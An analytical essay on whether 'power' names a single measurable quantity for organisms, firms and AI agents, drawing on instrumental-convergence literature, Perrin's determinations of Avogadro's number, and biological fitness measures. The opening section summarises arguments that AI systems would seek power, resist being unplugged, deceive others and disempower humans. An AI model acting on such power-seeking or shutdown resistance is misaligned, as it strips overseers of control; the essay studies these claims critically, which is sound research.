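# Whether power means the same thing for organisms, firms and AI agents

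## What is claimed when organisms, firms and AI agents are all said to seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same means, because those means are useful for so many purposes. An agent here is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People are agents, as are the many AI systems that now plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and on many accounts so are animals and companies. Power is the means people discuss most. Researchers who worry about advanced AI argue that a system with almost any goal would have some reason to gain and keep power, and that people might lose theirs as a result. Some of them support this argument by citing how living things compete for food and territory and how companies compete for customers.

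That evidence helps only if "power" refers to the same property in each case. A biologist may count surviving offspring, an economist may compare a price with a cost, and an AI researcher may calculate how many goals an agent can reach. Any of these could be treated as a measure of power, but they seem largely unrelated.

### Bostrom's claim and Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Instrumental values are things worth having for the sake of something else. Some are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many different goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. The paper discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an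 agent that wants only to compute digits of pi will compute more if it lasts longer and owns more computers.

Bostrom attaches conditions to the claim that agents will seek intelligence and resources. An agent that can consult reliable experts may have little use for its own intelligence. The paper's example of an organism that needs less intelligence is the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain. Extra resources may not be worth the effort when they are hard to acquire, and an agent may arrive after its rivals have taken them all.

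This early work rarely uses the word "power", as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney also shows that the list can easily be described in terms of power, since a dead agent has no power to pursue anything, and resources, information and better thinking all increase a living agent's power. Much of the AI risk literature now uses a definition from a footnote in Carlsmith (2021). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines power roughly as "the type of thing that helps a wide variety of agents" achieve many different objectives in some environment. This definition makes power useful almost automatically, which Carlsmith grants and critics have raised as an objection.

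Carlsmith still treats convergence as an empirical matter. An AI system that runs an electrical grid might have picked up a faulty objective, so that in certain storms it sends electricity to one town and leaves another dark. It could plan skilfully towards that end without ever considering a plan to get more control over the grid. The definition of power does not rule out such a system. People have to investigate whether training tends to produce systems like it.

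An agent may also not pursue something useful simply because it cares about other things. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain values would raise the chances of reaching a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those values. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction and gives the same reason: agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one. Thorstad adds a third claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and regards it as much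 harder to establish than either of the others. Defending this claim also takes a more demanding measure of power, because it requires saying how much power an agent would seek.

### Organisms, companies and machines in one argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a rational system will form subgoals about resources whatever its main goal is, because most goals require physical and computational resources and having more of them usually allows better outcomes. A robot whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to stop people from unplugging it and to get money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro calls these subgoals "drives" and compares them to the drives of humans and animals. Slides on his website, *minds making minds* (2011), attribute drives to any rational system. They state "Nothing special about AI here",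 and the next line extends the drives to "humans, corporations, animals, political groups".

(Bostrom shares the underlying idea and objects to the word. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.)

A second version of the argument explains power-seeking by selection rather than reasoning. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that behave selfishly towards other species typically have the advantage. He argues that competition among corporations and militaries will therefore produce AI agents that "automate human roles, deceive others, and gain power". Because the argument moves from biology to business to AI, the conclusion would be weaker if what counts as winning changed from one to the next.

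Some work compares the three fields without making this inference. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) briefly mentions earlier studies of convergence in behaviour, form or function: economic theories of accumulation, the repeated evolution of flight, and the edge detectors that many image-recognition networks learn. The paper does not claim that a wing is a kind of power, and its own argument rests on theorems.

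Suppose that organisms tend to gain A, firms tend to gain B, and AI agents in experiments tend to gain C. If A, B and C are the same property, a reader can pool the findings, and the similar behavior of such different agents becomes evidence of a general cause. If they are three different properties, observations of organisms gaining A are not evidence that AI agents gain C. One could still make the weaker argument that each kind of agent gains whatever is useful in its own setting. That may well be true, but it gives little guidance about what an AI agent would try to gain, or at whose expense.

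An organism or firm can have one of these properties without another. Domestic chickens outnumber people several times over, so they are very successful by the standard of offspring, but a chicken has little control over anything, including when it dies. A supermarket may sell more food than any other shop in town and still be unable to raise the price of bread, because customers would buy it from another shop.

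"Seek", like "power", can mean different things. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. Natural selection requires no planning, since a trait spreads when its bearers, which may be bacteria, leave more copies. Companies involve both processes, because managers plan and markets remove the firms whose plans fail. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, relies on this difference. It accepts that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", reproducing by themselves and competing without human supervision. Evidence from evolution is relevant to AI systems to the extent that they meet that condition, and a single AI agent can plan its way to more resources without meeting it.

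*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the conceptual argument for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence from AI systems weak, with some demonstrations in toy environments. Because the direct evidence was weak, the argument depended more on examples from outside AI.

### Resources, abilities and their use

Even within one domain, "power" may mean a resource an agent holds, an ability it has, or its use of that ability on some occasion. An experiment that Carlsmith describes contains all three. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and neither team earned anything for touching the objects. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers learned to get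 in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to reach the ramp first and lock it in the room with them.

The blocks and the ramp are resources. Being able to keep the seekers out is an ability, which depends on those resources, the walls of the room, the head start and the hiders' skill. Locking the ramp in a particular game is an exercise of that ability.

The political philosopher Peter Morriss warned against two confusions about power. The "vehicle fallacy" is equating a power with the resource it works through, though someone can own a piano and be unable to play it. The "exercise fallacy" is equating a power with its use, though a pianist keeps the ability to play when not playing. Both mistakes are easy to make when measuring power, because observers can see resources and actions but not abilities. For instance, counting a stag's victories understates its strength if rivals walk away because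 it is so formidable. To measure an ability, an observer has to work out what would happen if the agent tried, which takes an experiment or a model.

Carlsmith's definition leaves unclear which of these it covers, since money, skill and freedom of movement all help many agents pursue many objectives. Turner and colleagues define power more precisely, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. But one of their illustrations is the saying "money is power", which is true only where somebody will accept the money.

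In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales takes a further distinction from political philosophy, between power-to and power-over. Power-to is an agent's capacity to do a broad range of things or, in the terms most useful here, to bring about outcomes. Power-over is a relation between agents. One agent has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do what the other would not otherwise have done. To compare animals, firms and machines, it helps to widen this definition slightly, to the ability to change what another agent does or gets. In the hide-and-seek game, the ramp gives the seekers power-to. The hiders have no obvious direct use for the ramp, but they lock it up because of what the seekers could do with it.

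The two can change independently. A person who learns to read gains power-to without taking any from their neighbours. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the team, but it would be odd to call the team disempowered. So showing that an AI agent has gained power-to does not show that people have lost anything. That requires separate evidence that the gain came at their expense or gave the agent control over them.

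Bales also distinguishes here between being able to control people and actually doing so. AI systems that ran the main military and economic systems could plausibly control people if they wished to, and Bales is willing to count that ability as a kind of domination even if they never gave an order. A researcher who recorded only orders would miss this kind of domination.

AI researchers usually make power-to precise with a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes an action in the present one. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t. For example, a market stall might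 have the states "open" and "closed for good". Each day the owner can trade, which leaves the stall open with probability 0.9 and closed with probability 0.1, or can shut it permanently. Suppose an open day has a reward of 1 and a closed day 0, with γ = 0.9. Starting from an open stall, the policy of always trading has a value V that satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 5.26. Shutting at once has a value of 1, so trading is the better policy. If the owner wants to retire and the rewards are swapped, shutting at once has a value of 9 and always trading about 4.74, although the stall and its probabilities are the same. Because the goal is separate from the rest of the model, researchers can ask how well placed an agent is across many goals. POWER, the formal measure that Turner and colleagues propose, answers this with an average over goals.

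### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists have long argued over whether two tests measure the same thing, and their terms are useful here. A construct is the property someone wants to measure, such as a child's arithmetic ability. An operationalization is a rule that turns the construct into something a person can observe or calculate. One rule might be to count the sums the child gets right in ten minutes. Another might be to have the child run a stall at the school fair and count how often customers get the correct change.

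If the children who do well at sums also do well at the stall, the two measures have convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring one construct agree. But measures also need discriminant validity, meaning that they don't track a construct they weren't meant to capture. A teacher's test made up of long word problems would lack it if the scores followed the children's reading more closely than their arithmetic. Measures of power could have the same problem, most obviously with size. Big animals win fights and big firms sell a lot, so two measures could agree very well because both track size.

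Measures also differ in how much information their numbers carry. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so the finishing places in a race don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one. "Twice as powerful" makes sense only if power has a ratio scale. Power may not even have a complete ordinal scale. Tarsney proves that no form of power that counts as a convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face.

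Two measures on different scales can still measure one construct. Finishing places and finishing times in a race both concern speed, and the places can be worked out from the times. But measures that share a name may measure different things, and assuming they are the same because of the name is called the jingle fallacy. For example, one questionnaire on "confidence" might ask how sure people are of their answers in a quiz, while another asks how comfortable they feel among strangers. A researcher who pooled the scores would be averaging two traits. Nobody would confuse the statistical power of a survey with the power of a car engine, because the meanings are too different. The meanings of power for a dominant animal, a dominant firm and an AI agent with many options are similar enough that a researcher could pool them by mistake, though pooling them might turn out to be right.

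A shared name and a loose resemblance among the examples are not enough to decide between those possibilities. Physicists once had a similar doubt about molecules. Jean Perrin answered it by collecting thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance, from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and radioactive decay.

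## What made thirteen measurements of Avogadro's number measurements of one thing?

A water molecule weighs about 18 times as much as a hydrogen atom and an oxygen molecule about 32 times as much, so 18 grams of water and 32 grams of oxygen contain the same number of molecules. That number is Avogadro's number, *N*, and its modern value is about 60.2 × 10²². The amount of any substance that contains *N* molecules is one gram-molecule, now called a mole. The French physicist Perrin was the first to use the name "Avogadro's number", according to Scientific American.

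Chemists in 1900 knew the relative weights of many molecules, but they could not calculate *N* from these ratios. If every molecule were twice as heavy and *N* were half as large, the ratios would stay the same. Nobody could count molecules under a light microscope either, because an oxygen molecule is more than a thousand times smaller than a wavelength of visible light. Some scientists doubted that molecules existed.

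Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, compared the problem to watching the sea from too far away to see the waves, when a rocking ship can still show that they are there. Perrin used microscopic grains of resin in water as his ships. The grains never stop moving, a phenomenon called Brownian movement after Robert Brown, the botanist who described it in 1827. If the grains move because water molecules keep hitting them, their behaviour should depend on how big the molecules are, and therefore on *N*.

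### How grains thin out with height

Gravity pulls the grains down while the Brownian movement scatters them. They settle into a distribution that is dense at the bottom and thin at the top, like the atmosphere. Perrin's formula for *N* is

*N* = *RT* ln(*n*₀/*n*) / (*v*(*D* − *d*)*gh*)

Here *n*₀ and *n* are the numbers of grains per unit volume at a lower level and at a height *h* above it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each grain has volume *v* and density *D*, the liquid has density *d*, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. *R* is the gas constant, which chemists already knew from measurements on gases, and *T* is the absolute temperature.

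To derive the formula, Perrin assumed that the grains obey the gas laws, with each grain counting for as much as one molecule. Grains at a concentration *n* then exert a pressure of *nRT*/*N*. Take a thin horizontal slice of the liquid, of height d*h*. The grains in it do not sink as a body, so the pressure from the grains below must exceed the pressure from those above by just enough to support their weight, less the buoyancy of the liquid:

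−(*RT*/*N*) d*n* = *nv*(*D* − *d*)*g* d*h*

Adding up the slices between the two levels gives ln(*n*₀/*n*) = *Nv*(*D* − *d*)*gh*/*RT*, which rearranges into the formula for *N*.

Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, gives all the figures for one experiment. The grains were of gamboge, a yellow resin used in watercolours, and had a radius of 0.212 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They were denser than the water by 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, and the temperature was 20 °C. Counts of 13,000 grains at four levels, 30 microns apart, gave concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The volume of a grain is therefore 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ cubic metres and its weight in water, *v*(*D* − *d*)*g*, is 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. *RT* is 2,437 joules per mole. From the lowest level to the highest is 90 microns, and ln(100/12) is 2.12, so

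*N* = 2,437 × 2.12 / (8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 90 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 71 × 10²²

Perrin reported 70.5 × 10²² for Avogadro's number. Calculating it separately from each of the three 30-micron steps would give about 76, 74 and 64 × 10²², which suggests how much the counts varied.

Perrin had to measure the terms on the right of the equation. To get grains of one size, he spent months centrifuging a kilogram of gamboge and ended with a few tenths of a gram. Three methods of finding the density of one batch agreed to about one part in a thousand. Counting 11,000 grains from an emulsion of known strength gave a radius of 0.212 microns, and timing how fast a cloud of grains sank gave 0.213. To count moving grains, Perrin looked through a needle hole in a piece of foil, so that he saw at most five or six at a time.

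Perrin and his colleagues then varied the experiment, using grains whose volumes differed by up to a factor of fifty and replacing gamboge with another resin and water with glycerine. In one glycerine mixture the grains were lighter than the liquid and gathered at the top. *N* stayed between 65 and 72 × 10²² throughout. Coko, in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, would call this result robust because it survived changes to the set-up, and reserves the term "multiple-determined" for a result that independent procedures reach. Perrin's changes might not have exposed a mistake in the assumption that a grain counts as one molecule, so the value also needed to be checked by an independent procedure.

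### How far a grain wanders

Albert Einstein supplied a second formula in 1905. Mark where a grain is, wait for a time *t*, and measure how far it has moved along one horizontal line. Repeat this many times, square the distances and take their mean, *x*². Then

*x*² = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*)

where *a* is the radius of the grain and *η* is the viscosity of the liquid, its resistance to flow. In a settled emulsion, the grains that sink under their own weight must balance those that drift upward from the crowded layers. The speed of sinking depends on the weight divided by the drag, and Stokes' law puts the drag on a sphere at 6π*ηa* times its speed. How steeply the grains thin out also depends on their weight. When Einstein equated the two flows the weight cancelled, leaving *x*²/2*t* = *RT*/(6π*ηaN*).

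Perrin recorded 500 movements, each over 30 seconds, of grains with a radius of 0.367 microns. The root mean square distance across the horizontal plane was 7.84 microns, so the mean square along a single line was half of 7.84², or 30.7 square microns. If the water was at about 20 °C, this gives *N* ≈ 69 × 10²². Perrin's most accurate series gave 68.8 × 10²².

The height formula contains the cube of the grain's radius, inside the volume *v*, while the displacement formula contains only the radius itself. If Perrin had underestimated the radius by 10 per cent, the height method would have overstated *N* by 37 per cent and the displacement method by 11 per cent. The density of the grains affects only the height formula, and the viscosity of the liquid affects only the displacement formula. An error in the radius, density or viscosity would therefore have tended to make the two values of *N*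 disagree.

For a while the measurements seemed to disagree. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed Brownian movement and found that the grains did not obey Einstein's formula. Coko recounts in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that Perrin at first concluded that Einstein had made some unjustified assumption. He then tried the formula on grains whose radius was already known from the height experiments, and it worked. Perrin thought Henri's method was sound in principle and never found out what had gone wrong.

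### The thirteen values

Near the end of *Atoms* is a table of every determination that Perrin accepted.

| Phenomenon | *N* ÷ 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian movement: distribution of grains with height | 68.3 |
| Brownian movement: displacement | 68.8 |
| Brownian movement: rotation | 65 |
| Brownian movement: diffusion | 69 |
| Scattering of light by a fluid near its critical point | 75 |
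| Blue of the sky | 60 (with Perrin's question mark) |
| Spectrum of a black body | 64 |
| Charge on small spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge on alpha particles | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy radiated | 60 |

The highest value is a quarter above the lowest. The mean is 66 and the standard deviation about 4.5. Eleven of the thirteen exceed the modern value, and Perrin's adopted figure, 68.5, is about 14 per cent too high. So the methods agreed with one another without being especially accurate. They had agreed much less closely a few years earlier. In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909), the French original of the 1910 translation, Perrin could only narrow the value to between 30 and 150 using the blue of the sky, and to between 60 and 150 using the movement of ions in water.

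Some of these experiments had little in common with watching grains. The helium method, for example, involves no Brownian movement, viscosity or Stokes' law. Radium emits alpha particles, each of which becomes a helium atom. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the particles by the jerks they caused in an electrical instrument, and found that a gram of radium by itself emits 34 billion a second. That makes 1.07 × 10¹⁸ helium atoms a year, and this helium fills 39 cubic millimetres. A gram-molecule of helium, like one of any gas, fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it contains about 62 × 10²² atoms.

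### Four conditions for a common measure

A bridge law is an equation that relates something observable to the quantity a researcher wants, and that has its own supporting evidence. The height and displacement formulas are bridge laws for *N*. Thirteen numbers between 60 and 75 would mean little if their equations had described different things, or if the physicists had been free to adjust those equations. The agreement was evidence about a single quantity because four conditions held, at least approximately.

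1. The same quantity stands in every bridge law. A shared symbol or name is not enough. Some of the methods find the electric charge on a single ion and work out *N* from the total charge that a gram-molecule of such ions carries in electrolysis, when a current passes through a solution. That is legitimate only if an ion in a gas carries the same charge as an ion in a solution, which nobody could take for granted. Perrin credits John Townsend with showing in 1900 that the two charges are equal to within about 1 per cent.

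2. Researchers measure every other term separately. Einstein also tried to find *N* from the speed at which sugar spreads through water. That speed fixes only the product of *N* and the radius of a sugar molecule, at 3.2 × 10¹⁶ with the radius in centimetres. A radius of 5 × 10⁻⁸ gives *N* = 64 × 10²², and a radius of 8 × 10⁻⁸ gives 40 × 10²². Anyone free to choose the radius could get any value they liked, so Einstein needed a second equation, which linked the volume of the molecules to how much sugar thickens water.

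3. The results are in one unit, or in units with a tested conversion between them. Every entry in Perrin's table is a number of molecules per gram-molecule, so it makes sense to say that 68 is about 10 per cent more than 62. The charge on an ion is in a different unit, but electrolysis supplies the conversion. A gram-molecule of singly charged ions carries 29 × 10¹³ electrostatic units, and dividing this by Rutherford's value for one ion, 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰, gives 62 × 10²².

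4. The values could have disagreed. Before the height experiments nobody could rule out that the grains would spread evenly, which would have made *N* close to zero, or that they would all end up on the bottom, which would have made it practically infinite. The people involved must also be unable to steer their results towards each other. Perrin noted that one of the helium calculations came only after the Brownian results were in print, and that the various methods could not have influenced one another even unconsciously.

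Einstein's work on sugar tested the second and fourth conditions. The original thickening equation gave *N* = 40 × 10²², far below the other values. Perrin's student Bancelin tried the equation on emulsions of resin grains, whose volume could be measured, and found that the grains thickened the liquid more than it predicted. Einstein then found an error in the calculation. The corrected equation matched Bancelin's measurements and raised *N* to 65 × 10²². The correction is convincing because the evidence for it came from the thickness of emulsions. If Einstein had changed the equation just to get a better *N*, the new agreement with the other values would not have counted as evidence.

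When all four conditions hold, *N* can drop out of the calculation. The height and displacement formulas both contain *RT*/*N*, so combining them gives

*x*² = *v*(*D* − *d*)*ght* / (3π*ηa* ln(*n*₀/*n*))

A person with a microscope and a few other instruments can measure every term in this equation. Combined with the counts above, it implies that grains of 0.212 microns in water at 20 °C should typically move about 7 microns along a horizontal line in 30 seconds. Perrin likewise noted that eliminating *N* from the table's thirteen equations leaves twelve that connect observable quantities. With one of them, a physicist could use the brightness of the yellow light from a furnace to predict how fast tiny spheres diffuse in water.

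This is a much stricter standard than convergent validity, since nobody can calculate a child's score on one arithmetic test from the score on another. Psychologists usually have to settle for convergent validity, and researchers who study power may have to as well. Also, *N* is the same everywhere, whereas power, if it is a quantity, varies from one agent to the next. Two measures of power would therefore have to agree for each agent, as two thermometers agree in both hot and cold water.

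Measures that fail these conditions may still be measures of the same quantity. A gram of water contained a definite number of molecules long before anyone could count them. Failing the conditions means only that agreement between the measures is weak evidence of a single quantity.

### What the agreement showed

Philosophers disagree about what Perrin's table proved, and even about whether Perrin needed it. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, quotes two of the best-known readings and rejects both as accounts of what Perrin was doing. Wesley Salmon argued that if molecules did not exist, the experiments would be unrelated and their agreement would be "an utterly astonishing coincidence". He concluded that the results must have a common cause, which is that matter really consists of such particles. Nancy Cartwright gave the agreement a more limited role.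 She argued that any one of the phenomena would be convincing if physicists were sure how atoms produced it, but usually they are not, so a result might be an artefact of the experiment. It would be strange for thirteen artefacts to match, so real molecules are the more probable cause.

How strange it would be depends on how independent the methods are, because a shared mistake could also make their results agree. Four of the thirteen values in the table come from Brownian movement and another four from radioactivity, so the table contains fewer than thirteen independent checks. In the radioactivity calculations, *N* is proportional to the number of alpha particles counted. If Rutherford and Geiger had counted 10 per cent too many, all four values based on their count would have been 10 per cent too high. Agreement between the two groups is therefore better evidence than agreement within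 either.

Mayo thinks Perrin's study of Brownian movement did not depend on the other phenomena. Perrin put the theory of Brownian movement through several of what Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Einstein's theory implies that the movements of a grain follow the bell curve of random error. Perrin redrew the 500 recorded movements from a common starting point, and the number that ended in each ring around it was close to the number the theory predicted. Robert Hudson also gives the most importance to a single procedure, the height method. According to Coko's summary, Hudson holds that this method was so reliable that Perrin could use it to check the accuracy of the others.

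Mayo and Hudson give good reasons to trust a value from Brownian movement. But even careful work with resin grains could not show that this value was also the number of helium atoms in 22,400 cubic centimetres of gas, because that required measuring helium.

Bas van Fraassen accepts that the comparison matters but denies that it has to prove molecules real. On this reading, Perrin gave *N* an "empirical grounding". The kinetic theory, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, contained a number that experimenters had struggled to determine. Perrin showed how to determine it by measurement, using the theory's equations, and that different methods gave the same value. Chen and Hricko take an intermediate position in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*. They argue that Perrin justified belief in molecules as separate, unobservable particles, because determining how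 many there are in a given amount is a reason to think they exist. They do not think Perrin confirmed the kinetic theory, since Perrin had used it as a tool to obtain *N*.

Coko disagrees with that last point. No single determination could have supported both the value of *N* and the assumptions used to reach it. But if those assumptions had been badly wrong, the result would probably not have matched values that rested on other assumptions. Coko's argument is persuasive where the assumptions differ, as they do between the measurements that used resin grains and those that used radium. Researchers who measure power therefore need not prove every bridge law beyond doubt before they start comparing results, but they do need bridge laws that could fail independently. The four conditions don't depend on whether molecules are real, so van Fraassen could accept them as readily as Salmon.

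George Smith and Raghav Seth raise a harder problem about the first condition. They describe Perrin's work as theory-mediated measurement, which means inferring an inaccessible quantity from an accessible one through a theoretical relation between them. They argue that Perrin's experiments directly gave the average kinetic energy of the grains. To get from there to *N*, Perrin had to assume that a molecule of the liquid has the same average energy as a grain. This assumption was open to question at the time because other methods were giving lower values of *N*. The Brownian values in the table run from 65 to 69, against 64 for the black-body spectrum and 62.5 for the charge on alpha particles. Physicists now accept that the energies are equal, so the excess must have come from errors in the experiments. In 1913, though, someone could reasonably have suspected that the Brownian experiments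 were measuring something slightly different from what the other methods measured.

The suspicion could arise only because the results were numbers. Earlier arguments from Brownian movement to molecules had been qualitative, as Coko points out. The movement never stops, it is livelier in smaller grains, and nothing outside the liquid seems to affect it, all of which suggests that the liquid consists of moving particles. But these facts did not show that the particles were the molecules physicists had postulated to explain gases, since they might have been much larger or smaller. That doubt went away when *N* came out at about 68 × 10²² from the grains and 62 × 10²² from the viscosity of gases. If a stag, a company and an AI agent all get their way more often when they hold more resources, that agreement is also qualitative, and it leaves open whether they each have more of the same thing.

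## What do biologists measure when one organism prevails over another?

When one stag drives another off a hillside, a biologist can measure the winner's success in several ways. Resource-holding potential is an animal's ability to win a fight over a resource. Dominance rank is its place in a group, worked out from who gives way to whom. Fitness concerns its success in leaving offspring. These are not all measures of one thing called power, because although a big stag may score highly on all three, in many other animals a high score on one goes with a low score on another.

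### Fitness as a propensity

In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty put forward the propensity interpretation of fitness, which defines an organism's fitness by its chances of leaving no offspring, one, two and so on. A propensity is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing brings it out. Salt, for example, is soluble even in a dry jar. Suppose two genetically identical beetles live under the same log, and a hiker steps on one before it has bred, while the other leaves forty offspring. The two had equal fitness, because their bodies and surroundings gave them the same chances. This interpretation avoids a circular explanation. If fitness meant the number of offspring, the surviving beetle would be fitter by definition, and it would explain nothing to say that fitter organisms leave more offspring.

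The standard version uses these chances to calculate an expected number of offspring. A beetle that is equally likely to leave no offspring or six has a fitness of 3. Millstein, in *Probability in Biology*, describes fitness as a "probabilistic ability" to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population. On this definition, fitness resembles power-to, but it is the ability to bring about only one kind of outcome.

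Nobody can observe a propensity directly. The biologist Günter Wagner argued in *The Measurement Theory of Fitness* (2010) that fitness, unlike weight, has no definition apart from the theory of natural selection, and that biologists should build the measure from competition between pairs of types. Laboratories already collect this kind of evidence by growing strains together and tracking how their proportions change, which *Using colony size to measure fitness in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* calls the most widely used method. If the ratio of strain A to strain B doubles each generation, A is twice as fit as B. If the ratio of B to C triples each generation, the ratio of A to C should grow sixfold. When every pair obeys this multiplication rule, each strain has a single fitness value on a ratio scale.

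The rule can fail if A makes a poison that harms C but not B, because A would then gain on C faster than the other two results imply. Something similar may happen when many strains grow together. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* reanalyses measurements of 46 strains of a pneumonia bacterium, each lacking one gene. Researchers had grown each strain in an equal mixture with the normal strain, and had also grown all the mutants together. The two methods gave different fitness values, and the size of the error when the mutants grew together tended to rise with the strain's fitness in the paired test (the correlation was 0.40, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one).

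### Which average?

Two measures of fitness can rank the same organisms differently even when every count is exact. For example, two types of annual plant might reproduce without mating in a place where dry and wet years alternate. A steady plant leaves 2 surviving offspring every year. A variable plant leaves 1 in a dry year and an average of 3.5 in a wet year. The variable type is fitter by arithmetic mean, at 2.25 offspring a year against 2, but the steady type leaves more descendants over time. Over two years, one steady plant becomes 2 × 2 = 4 plants, and one variable plant becomes an average of 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. After ten years, the steady plant has 1,024 descendants and the variable plant about 525.

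Populations grow by multiplication, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same total. It is 2 for the steady type and √3.5, or about 1.87, for the variable type.

Now suppose that every year half of the variable plants land in dry spots and leave 1 offspring, while the other half land in wet spots and leave 3.5. The whole type then grows by a factor of 2.25 every year, and one plant has about 3,325 descendants after ten years. Each plant still has an even chance of dry or wet conditions, but the plants no longer all have bad luck in the same year. So the arithmetic mean is the right one when luck varies between individuals in a large population, and the geometric mean is the right one when the whole type has good and bad years together.

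In *On geometric mean fitness*, Autzen and Okasha (2022) give the general result that the type with the highest geometric mean will come to dominate a large population in the long run, if the environment varies at random and nothing limits growth. This may take a very long time. If wet and dry years came at random with equal chances, the variable plants would still have a 38 per cent chance of being ahead after ten years, and about a 14 per cent chance after a hundred.

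The geometric mean also does not determine which populations survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. In one set of runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95, a level at which a population eventually dies out, and varied how much the growth rate fluctuated. Populations with larger fluctuations were more often still alive after 100 generations.

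Measures of fitness can also rank organisms differently because of the timing of births. Suppose one type of organism leaves 2 offspring at the age of one year and dies, and another leaves 3 at the age of two and dies. The late breeder is fitter if we count lifetime offspring, but the early breeder is fitter if we compare growth rates, because its numbers double every year while the late breeder's multiply by only √3, or about 1.73. Autzen and Okasha explain that when crowding limits the population, the right measure depends on whether crowding mainly kills adults, kills young or reduces births.

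They conclude that no fitness measure is correct in every case. Biologists choose between measures by asking whether the type with the highest value would be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly all of a population has it, a rare alternative cannot spread. The measures therefore share the purpose of identifying such strategies. Some can also be converted exactly into one another. For example, a type that doubles each generation has a "Wrightian" fitness of 2 and a "Malthusian" fitness of ln 2, or about 0.69. *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2013) shows that the choice between these two measures can still change how a researcher interprets an experiment.

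### The ability to win a fight

The biologist Geoff Parker introduced resource-holding potential, or RHP, in 1974. Looking back on that work, Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules*, lists four quantities that can decide a contest between two animals: the RHP of each and the value of the resource to each. A fight costs both animals time, energy and perhaps injury, and RHP determines how fast the costs mount. If *V* is what an animal would gain from the resource and *c* is its cost per minute, animal B should withdraw when

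*V*_B / *c*_B < *V*_A / *c*_A

Both *V* and *c* are in units of fitness. Suppose a patch of food would give A 2 extra offspring and B 3, and that each minute of fighting reduces A's offspring by 0.1 and B's by 0.3. A could fight for 20 minutes before losing more offspring than the food would add, and B for only 10, so B should leave at once, although it has more to gain. If B were starving and the food were worth 9 offspring to it, its limit would be 30 minutes and A should leave instead, even though neither animal's fighting ability would have changed.

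Fitness and RHP therefore measure different things, even though one equation connects them, much as Perrin's equation connects the radius of a grain and Avogadro's number. Biologists measure the animals' gains and losses in fitness, and RHP affects how quickly the losses accumulate.

Sometimes neither strength nor need decides a contest. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) considered two evenly matched animals, one of which found the resource first. Suppose winning the resource adds 2 offspring and an injury subtracts 6. If owners always fight back, an intruder that attacks is equally likely to win or be injured, so its expected payoff is (2 − 6)/2 = −2. It does better to retreat, which has a payoff of 0. If intruders always retreat, an owner loses nothing by being ready to fight. "Fight if you own it, retreat if you don't" is therefore evolutionarily stable.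 In the model, the opposite rule, under which owners always give way, is also stable.

Animals that have won recently are also more likely to behave aggressively and win again, while recent losers tend to keep losing. According to *The effect of brief or prolonged bouts of winning or losing*, this happens even between animals with no underlying difference in ability or motivation. A tally of victories therefore reflects hunger, ownership and past results as well as RHP.

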